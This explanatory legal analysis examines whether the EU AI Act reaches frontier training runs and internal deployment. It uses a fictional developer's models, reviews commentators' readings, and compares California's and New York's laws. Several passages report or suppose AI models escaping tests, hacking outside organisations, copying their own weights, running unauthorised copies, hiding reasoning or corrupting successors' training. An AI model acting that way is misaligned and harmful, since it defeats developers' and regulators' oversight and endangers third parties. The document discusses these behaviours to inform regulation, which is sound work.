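# Proposals to extend the EU AI Act to frontier training runs and internal deployment

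## When the AI Act's duties for frontier models begin

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. As with other EU product legislation, most of its duties begin when a company brings a product to market or into use. For frontier models, the most capable models of their time, this leaves two earlier periods in dispute: the training run, which is the computation that produces a model, and internal deployment, when only the developer's own staff can use the model. Some commentators hold that the Act already covers internal use. Others want the EU to amend the Act to cover it, or to require developers to notify a regulator or obtain a licence before training. A further group opposes any new duty.

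All of them argue from the same few definitions. The Digital Omnibus, a simplification law that amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, did not change those definitions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this in a marked-up copy of the amended text.

### Systems, models and systemic risk

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, decisions or similar outputs. Examples include chatbots and programs that rank job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can use it as a component in many systems.

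A provider's duties for an AI system depend largely on what the system is for, while its duties for a model depend on what the model can do. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk for systems, from banned practices down to uses with minimal or no risk. For models, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

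The next tier up is the general-purpose model with systemic risk, the nearest thing in EU law to a frontier model. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Act presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but excludes compute used only for evaluation. A provider can try to rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

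### Placing on the market and putting into service

Article 2(1)(a) determines which providers the Act covers, wherever they are established. It lists those "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for models it lists only those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models".

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system or model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Putting into service, defined in Article 3(11), applies only to systems. It means that a provider supplies a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use in the ...". A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

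The Act therefore expressly makes a company's own use a trigger for duties on systems, but not on models. Under Article 3(3), a company that develops a system becomes its provider by putting it into service, but the developer of a model becomes its provider only by placing it on the market. A developer that builds a powerful model and keeps it for its own engineers can thus argue that it has never become a provider. That argument is contested, mainly because a recital (part of the explanatory preamble) treats some internal uses as placing on the market.

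Two research exemptions also complicate when the duties begin. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and it can cover a model for its whole life. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models", but only until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. It does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, and other EU law continues to apply. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

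The drafting is not tidy. Both exemptions refer to models that someone puts into service, a step that Article 3(11) defines for systems only.

### What providers owe under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a page based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation, including an account of training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give information about the model to companies that build systems on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

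Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, set out in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty on systemic risk covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. This wording gives some support to the view that Article 55 applies before release, but it describes the source of a risk and does not settle when the duty starts.

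The Act's recitals add that providers should take appropriate measures over the model's whole lifecycle. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities and often follows smaller experiments. It includes all later development of the model by the same provider.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, request measures such as mitigation or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

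### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 leave open much of how providers should comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out a method for providers that choose to sign it. Other providers must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance to the Commission. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and where the two define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails.

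Some of these commitments are continuous. Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". They run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points chosen and justified beforehand, for example a given amount of training compute, a stage of development or a widening of access. Measure 4.2 has a similar reach, although it does not repeat the lifecycle phrase. Signatories may continue to develop, market or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Under the glossary, "use" includes the signatory's own use of the model.

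Other commitments have deadlines. A signatory must adopt a Framework, its general account of how it manages systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold, and no later than two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Model Report is more revealing because it contains the evaluation results, a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and a description of how the signatory has used the model so far, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The signatory must give the AI Office access to this report by the time it places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version.

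A signatory must therefore manage risk during training and internal use, but it does not have to explain in detail how it did so until release. If its staff use a model for six months before release, the AI Office may not read about that period until it is over. If the signatory never places the model on the market, no deadline for the detailed explanation applies.

### Two separate questions

Much of the debate conflates two questions that need different answers. The first is what duties a provider has before it releases a model. The second is whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases.

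The European Commission states in its guidelines that providers of a model intended for release must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from the start of pre-training. This seems to conflict with the exemption in Article 2(8). The Commission has also written, in a general set of questions and answers, that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act. The guidelines are the better indication of what the AI Office will do, because they deal with the lifecycle directly, while the questions and answers summarise the exemption in passing. Neither text would bind a court. The disagreement matters less in practice because by the day of release a provider needs a record of how it trained and tested the model and, if it follows the Code, a completed risk assessment. It can hardly produce either without having done much of the work earlier.

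If a company keeps a model internal, there is no release to trigger duties covering the model's earlier development. Coverage then depends on whether internal use can itself count as placing the model on the market. According to the Commission's guidelines, it sometimes can, for instance where a company uses the model in internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". One can accept this position without accepting the Commission's account of the lifecycle, and vice versa.

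### One model from planning to withdrawal

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has its headquarters in Seattle and an engineering office in Dublin. It has signed the Code and intends to sell access to its next model, Heron, in the EU. Larkfield will train Heron, which has 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text). For some dense language models, the Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This formula gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for Heron, six times the threshold.

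While Larkfield is still planning, the duty with the clearest legal basis is notification under Article 52, which the Commission expects within two weeks of such an estimate. Notification also starts the Code's four-week period for the Framework. Larkfield carries out small experimental runs first, and Article 55 does not apply to them on the Commission's reading, because Heron's lifecycle has not yet begun. The Act does not require the company to seek approval before it starts the large run.

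The dispute over Article 2(8) mainly affects training. The Commission would expect risk assessment, cybersecurity and the copyright policy to be in place from the first day of pre-training. Larkfield's lawyers could reply that training a model is the clearest example of development activity before release, and that the company is not yet a provider. Larkfield has promised in the Code to test Heron at its trigger points and to halt development if the risks are unacceptable. But the Code is a means of showing compliance with the Act, so the AI Office seems able to enforce those promises only as far as Article 55 covers training. Data protection and copyright law apply either way. Larkfield has no duty to send test results to the AI Office during the run, or to pause for outside review.

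Three months before release, Larkfield builds Heron into a coding agent for its engineers. Giving the agent to the Dublin office appears to count as supplying a system for own use in the Union, and therefore as putting it into service. The resulting duties are light. The Act's prohibitions apply, as does the duty to support staff in learning to use AI, but the heavier requirements are for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and writing software is not normally one of them. The AI Office would generally supervise the agent, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives it exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same undertaking as the provider of the underlying model. If only the Seattle engineers had the agent, there would be no own use in the Union, though the Act can still apply to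 a foreign system whose output people use in the EU.

At this stage the Model Report is still not due, and whether Articles 53 and 55 apply to Heron itself is disputed. The answer depends on whether staff use of the agent places the model on the market, and on whether Larkfield's work falls under one of the research exemptions. If Heron copied its own weights (the trained parameters) out of Larkfield's secure storage, the Code would give the company five days from learning of the model's involvement to report the breach, but it is disputed whether the statutory duty behind that deadline applies yet.

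Most of the doubt ends once Larkfield offers Heron to EU customers through an online interface, because Articles 53 and 55 then apply in full. As a company from outside the EU, Larkfield must already have appointed an authorised representative in the Union. Under the Code, it has also completed a full risk assessment and delivered the Model Report. It updates the report at least every six months while Heron remains among its most capable models on the market, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace Heron. The duties now cover internal versions too. If Larkfield trains Heron further and keeps the stronger version for its staff, the Commission regards it as the same model, and a material gain in capability requires an updated Model Report within a reasonable time. But a new large pre-training run starts a new model, which returns Larkfield to the planning stage. It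 can be hard to tell a new version from a new model, since developers also merge models and distil one into another. The Commission acknowledges this difficulty and deliberately uses a broad notion of a model to address it.

Two years later Larkfield closes public access to Heron but keeps the weights, and its engineers continue to use them. Post-market monitoring and the regular six-monthly updates end. Under the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, Larkfield must keep the documentation for at least ten years after release and protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is free to download by then. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires it to delete them. The Commission counts use as part of the lifecycle, which suggests that Larkfield must also keep assessing systemic risk, but this is less certain because the Act gives no end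 date. Only Larkfield's staff now use Heron, as they would a model that was never released, but the company still has duties for Heron because of the earlier release. Its duties for a model it had never released would depend on the contested reading of "placing on the market".

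## The view that the Act already covers internal use

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Matteo Pistillo, 2026) sets out four ways the Act could cover an AI system that only its developer's staff can use. Pistillo first made the argument in a memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their evaluators. Apollo summarised it in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Pistillo treats the question as open and examines the objections. But if his preferred reading is right, the EU does not need to amend the Act to cover most internal use within its borders.

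All four routes concern AI systems, and they impose few duties when the system is not high-risk, such as a coding agent. The duties aimed at frontier risk, in Articles 53 and 55, fall on providers of models. To reach them, the argument needs a further step, which depends on Recital 97.

### Own use in the Union

The first route relies on the words "for own use in the Union" in Article 3(11), the definition of putting into service. That definition refers to "supply", which the Act does not define, so Pistillo equates it with making available, a term that other EU product laws define as supply. A provider can put a system into service free of charge. The system must be for its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, and a company that builds a tool for its engineers intends them to use it. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users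 inside and outside the company. On Pistillo's reading, a developer puts an internal system into service when it gives staff in an EU office access to it.

This is the best supported of the four routes because the words "own use" appear in an article, so the argument does not depend on a recital or another law. A developer might object that supply normally involves two parties, but requiring two parties here would leave the reference to own use with no function.

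The geographical limit is a harder problem. Pistillo accepts that it remains unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The phrase clearly covers an engineer working in Dublin, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that runs on servers in Ireland for a team in San Francisco, since the words could refer to the location of the user or of the machine.

### A broad reading of placing on the market

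The Act also covers a system once its provider places it on the market, and Pistillo asks whether in-house use could count as doing so. The definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Act does not define. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation defines it more broadly, to include use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". If that definition applied to the AI Act, a company would place a system on the market by giving it to its EU staff for their work. This reading would have larger consequences than the own-use route, because the Act's definition of placing on the market also applies to models.

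Pistillo has doubts about this broad reading. The ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" does not suggest a tool that never leaves the company. The broad reading would also make the difference between placing on the market and putting into service matter only outside a business context. The drafters also used different wording, since own use must be "in the Union", while making available concerns use "on the Union market". The comparison with the deforestation regulation may even support the narrower reading, because that regulation includes a company's own business use in its definition of commercial activity. The AI Act mentions own use only in the definition of putting into service, which applies only to systems.

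The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the broad reading some support. They include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market, and Pistillo quotes those words. But he omits the qualification that these processes are essential for a product or service the company provides to third parties. The example therefore supports only the narrower view that in-house use counts when customers depend on it.

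### Deployers and output

Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that are established or located in the EU. Pistillo finds nothing in the definition of a deployer that excludes a company using a system it built itself. It does not matter where the company built the system, and even a foreign developer could qualify through its staff in the EU.

This reading is hard to fault, but it places few duties on internal use. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists what deployers of high-risk systems must do, including human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months. But an agent that writes research code is not normally a high-risk system, and Articles 53 and 55 do not apply to deployers.

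Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an internal system abroad to automate AI research and shares the results with its staff in the EU, who use them. Recital 12 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as kinds of output, and internal systems produce all of these.

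The breadth of this provision worries lawyers who advise companies. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators included it partly to stop companies from sending EU data abroad for processing and taking back the result. But as worded, it could apply to a foreign provider because someone shared a single piece of AI-generated content in the EU. The Commission has since written, in guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" downstream use should not by itself trigger those duties. That would help a developer whose research happened to reach Europe, but would do little for one that sent the research to its own Dublin office. Like the deployer route, this provision covers systems and not models.

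### How an internal model can count as placed on the market

On a first reading, the Act's wording on models favours a developer who argues that internal use is not covered. Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing models on the market, and under Recital 97 the duties apply "once" a provider has done so.

Pistillo replies with another sentence of the same recital. When a provider integrates its own model into its own system, and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Together with the own-use route, this gives an argument in four steps:

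1. A developer builds its model into a system, such as a coding agent.
2. It gives staff in the EU access to the agent, and so puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the agent now counts as placed on the market.
4. The developer is therefore the model's provider. It owes the duties in Article 53 and, if the model has systemic risk, those in Article 55.

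Pistillo finds this more persuasive than the broad reading of the market. The first step is rarely in doubt, because a model needs an interface, tools and permissions before staff can do much with it. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), combining a model with a user interface is also enough to make a system. Pistillo concludes that few useful in-house models would fall outside the Act.

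He adds a weaker argument from consequences. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover in-house systems based on narrower, less capable models while leaving out the most capable ones. But as he notes elsewhere in the chapter, a system that contains a general-purpose model could remain covered as a system, with only the model duties missing. The most capable in-house systems would then not be entirely outside the Act, though the gap would still be large because Article 55 contains the duties on systemic risk.

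The main objection comes from the next sentence of Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full. The model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", if these are not essential to what it supplies to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not answer it, although it could cover much internal deployment. A developer could argue that a coding agent saves its engineers time but the company could serve its customers without it. This argument would be weaker if agents wrote most of the company's product code.

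Supporters of coverage can cite the next sentence, under which models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential negative effects. One can read this as removing the most powerful models from the exception, especially since it comes directly afterwards. A developer could answer that the "relevant" obligations are those for models already on the market, so the sentence leaves open what counts as placing a model on the market. But "always" would then add very little, so the first reading is more natural.

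Even so, Recital 97 may not cover a model that a developer keeps for research, because it excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. As the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* shows, the definition in Article 3(63) has a wider exclusion because it omits the word "sole". A model outside that definition is not a general-purpose model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk, however capable it is.

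### Whether building a successor is scientific research

Developers already use their models to help build later ones, as Anthropic does with Claude. If this work is scientific research, Article 2(6) could exempt the model from the Act even where one of the four routes would otherwise bring it in.

Pistillo argues that the research exemption applies only if research is a company's sole reason for building a model and its sole use of it, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department does not qualify. Recital 25 supports this reading because it distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research and keeps other systems under the Act even when people use them for research.

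The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is any scientific development related to a product, or the further development of a substance, and can include trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo derives two criteria from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose.

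By these criteria, scientific research includes training a "model organism", a model given a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study that flaw in isolation, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Product-oriented work includes making better use of graphics processors, developing a training method that fixes weaknesses in current systems, and building a commercial successor.

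That conclusion seems right for the ordinary case if purpose is the only criterion, since the company intends to sell the result. Scale is a poor guide, because, as Pistillo himself points out, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose can also be hard to judge. A model might devise and test a new way of learning that its developer later adopts as the basis for its products, and nobody may know this at the time of the work.

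A developer could also cite Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Article 2(6) exempts "AI systems or AI models", so a company could put a general-purpose model into a system built only for research and claim the exemption for that system. It is unclear whether the model inside would also be exempt.

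### When testing becomes use

Pistillo distinguishes the research exemption in Article 2(6), which concerns what people use a model for, from the one in Article 2(8), which concerns work on a model before anyone deploys it. If internal deployment puts a system into service, the Article 2(8) exemption ends when staff first use the system. Recital 25 supports this reading, because it requires compliance once a provider puts into service a system that resulted from such pre-deployment work.

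In practice, the first use can be hard to date. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, for what the company called "provisional internal use and evaluation". Engineers who do real work with an unfinished model and report its faults are using it and testing it at the same time. A court might ask whether they relied on the results, but the Act contains no such criterion.

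A developer could also argue that Article 2(8) exempts the use of an old model to build a new one, because this is development work on a model not yet on the market. But under Pistillo's distinction, the exemption covers the work on the new model, not the use of the old one, which is already in service. However, if a model has not been built into a system, its first use by staff would not end the exemption, because the Act defines "putting into service" only for systems.

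Pistillo's reading, even if accepted in full, also leaves much of the period before internal deployment outside the Act and gives no legal basis for supervising a training run. He considers it unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts all of planning, pre-training and post-training (the later rounds that refine a model) or only some of these. The Commission's position covers more of this period, because it holds that a provider's duties for a model it intends to release apply from the start of pre-training.

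### Other commentators and the Commission

Whether the Act covers internal use became a more pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and that companies cannot assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". Andrš considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because that work often takes place inside the developer. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) makes a similarly qualified argument that developers had to report the Hugging Face incident under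 the Act but may not have to report future ones.

Others read the Act more narrowly. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the commentator Zhang Ying reads the definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market together. Zhang concludes that the duties for models depend on a release, which leaves a structural gap for research models that a company does not intend to release. According to the article, there is room for interpretation. The definitions do support Zhang's reading, and the obvious counterargument is the sentence in Recital 97 on models integrated into systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

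The narrow reading is most convincing for a test run before staff start using a model, and less convincing for a model that engineers use every day. Even Pistillo might accept it for such a test, depending on how much Article 2(8) exempts.

Despite this doubt, the Commission has begun asking providers for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel about the requests. Constantin reports that they cover security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement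 test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

The requests indicate that the Commission regards the containment of models during testing as part of its job, but they are not a decision that the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply models in the EU, so the AI Office can question them as providers without deciding that issue.

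### One unreleased model in three settings

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, trains a second model, Osprey, from scratch at a new laboratory in California. Training takes 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Larkfield decides never to release Osprey, and its engineers use the model through a coding agent.

The case for coverage is strongest if engineers in the Dublin office use the agent. Larkfield has then put the agent into service for its own use in the Union and is also a deployer there. Under Recital 97, Osprey then counts as placed on the market, so Articles 53 and 55 apply. Larkfield would rely on the exception for purely internal processes, and the AI Office would reply that models with systemic risk are "always" subject to the duties. The AI Office probably has the better argument. Its position would be weaker if Larkfield had built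 Osprey only for research, because the company could then invoke Article 2(6) and the definition in Article 3(63).

If only staff in California use the agent and its output stays there, none of the four routes applies, because there is no use, deployer or output in the Union. Osprey's capabilities are unchanged, and so are many of the risks, including theft of its weights and attacks on computers in Europe. But Article 2(1)(a) to (c) depends on where companies supply or use systems and their output, not on where harm might occur. A foreign developer could therefore avoid much of the Act's reach by withholding its internal tools and their output from its European staff.

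In the third and most difficult setting, staff in California use the agent to write accounting software, which Larkfield sells to customers in the EU. The code is the agent's output, and its use in Europe is foreseeable and not incidental, so Article 2(1)(c) probably covers the agent. This again creates few duties.

Articles 53 and 55 are harder to apply to Osprey itself. Larkfield has not put the agent into service in the Union, so the argument from Recital 97 lacks its second step. The AI Office could instead rely on the Commission's example of internal processes that are essential to a product for third parties. That argument would be strong if the software sent every customer query to Osprey, but weaker if Osprey had written some of the code a year earlier and engineers could have written it themselves.

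Larkfield might also use Osprey to generate training data for a successor that it sells in the EU. The Act would then apply fully to the successor. As a signatory of the Code, Larkfield would have to include in the successor's Model Report a high-level description of how it intends to develop that model further, including with the help of other models. The AI Office might first learn of Osprey from that description. It would still be debatable whether Osprey was "essential" to the successor.

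### Recitals, guidelines and the courts

The claim that the Act covers internal systems in an EU office rests on Article 3(11), which is binding law, but the claim that it also covers the models inside them rests mainly on a recital. Pistillo supports his reading with a 1989 Court of Justice judgment that a recital may help interpret a legal rule. Elsewhere in the chapter, though, he rejects a generous reading of Recital 109, on research exemptions, citing a series of the Court's judgments that a recital cannot depart from a law's articles.

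A developer could use the same principle against Recital 97. Article 2(1)(a) covers a model's provider only if it places the model on the market, and a recital that treats a model as placed there when nobody outside the company has received it arguably changes that rule. The AI Office would answer that the recital only explains what happens when a company supplies a model as part of a system. If the Court gave Recital 97 little weight, the developer would also lose the exception for purely internal processes, which appears in the recital and not in the articles, but it might no longer need that exception.

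For a model used only outside the EU, the argument depends even more on the Commission's guidelines, which it can revise without the Parliament or the Council. No court has ruled on any of these points. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and the question would probably first reach the Court if a company challenged a fine or order concerning an unreleased model.

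## Proposals to add internal-deployment duties to the Act

An amendment could settle whether the Act covers internal use without waiting for a court. Apollo Research contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which expressly mentions internal use. An amendment could also adapt the Act's duties to models that only staff use, which a favourable ruling could not do. The current duties suit products that companies release in versions, while an internal model can change every day.

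The case for new duties starts with developers' own staff using their strongest models first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Internal versions may lack the safety filters of public ones, and they often have access to training infrastructure and security controls.

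Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. If they are right, a law whose duties start at release will miss more of the most capable models over time.

### Why release-based rules fit internal use badly

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's rules with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US Senate bill. It finds three gaps in all four: unclear scope, checks at fixed points on systems that keep changing, and regulators who do not know what to ask for.

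They largely share Pistillo's reading of the AI Act's scope, but they argue that the Code of Practice leaves further room for discretion because signatories set their own systemic risk tiers and acceptance criteria. A company could therefore describe its offices as a low-risk environment and apply weaker safeguards there than it would for customers.

Checks at fixed points work for products with stable versions, which is what customers usually want. But inside a company, engineers can fine-tune a model daily, connect it to other systems and split it into variants. The Code deals with this better than a yearly review would, because signatories must update the Model Report when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. However, the signatory decides what is material. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company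 assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March its capabilities may be very different, even though the company could call each change minor.

The lack of information is the hardest gap to close. Customers, researchers and competitors can observe a released model, but none of them sees an internal one. A regulator that can demand documents still has to know that there is something to ask about. The Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the US Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

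Kwon and Casper describe possible remedies without recommending one or proposing an amendment to the AI Act. They do defend the general principle that a system used internally should meet the same safety and security requirements as a comparable system offered to customers. If the EU applied this principle, Larkfield would owe the Article 55 duties for Osprey, its unreleased model, as it does for Heron, which it sells.

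### What each proposal asks for

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies prepare two documents before their staff start using a system. A system card would describe the system and its test results, and a safety case would give a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Companies would share both with selected government agencies. The paper also proposes an oversight board and channels for staff to report concerns. These proposals are addressed to companies, and a legislature would have to enact them to make them legal duties.

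In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney worry that an internal model could run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, leak its own code or corrupt the training of its successor. They recommend that the US government learn more about internal systems through expanded evaluations and give companies intelligence about attackers. In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, they call for mandatory transparency about companies' most capable internal systems and how companies deploy and secure them. They also suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development. The essay sets no trigger or schedule for reporting.

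Delaney and colleagues wrote a voluntary reporting guide that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code together. The developer would report to the regulator on its riskiest internal system and argue that using it does not add meaningfully to the risk from publicly available systems. The argument covers the model's means, motive and opportunity. Evidence on means includes the model's skill at AI research and its ability to hide its reasoning. Evidence on motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against its developer. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how closely the company monitors it.

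The developer would answer similar questions about employees who might steal or misuse the model. Those answers would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, since details of the safeguards could help a thief. Under the guide, developers would also set out the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for developers to answer. They give priority to four, which they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

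- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Developers would publish a summary and send the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. They would report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues also define internal deployment more broadly than most, including any model that performs privileged tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. Delaney and colleagues include a released model only if the internal version has enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters.

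Other American groups want more disclosure but give less detail. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls for greater visibility into internal deployments and for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, describes undisclosed models as a loophole that US policy still needs to close.

In an open letter, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, focus on the existing rules. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they ask EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about matters such as compute use and evaluation results.

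None of these is a proposal to amend the Act. The two reporting schemes from 2026 would be the easiest to add to it, because they were designed with the Code in mind. Legislators would still have to decide which developers must report and when.

### The laws in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the closest enacted precedents for internal-deployment duties. Both require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

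California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks as identical and notes that incident reports in New York must state whether internal use was involved. New York goes further on registration. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services.

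| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the regulator learns whom the rules cover | No registration | Disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Notification of models above 10^25 FLOP under Article 52 of the Act, disputed for models never released |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | As in California | Part of the Model Report, due around the time the developer places the model on the market |
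| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The quarterly summary is most worth copying because it does not depend on a release. Larkfield would have to report on Osprey in California even if it never sold access to the model. But Kwon and Casper point out that developers submit only a summary, without the underlying evaluation data or incident logs. Neither law defines "extensively", although New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services rulemaking powers, and the office could perhaps clarify the term.

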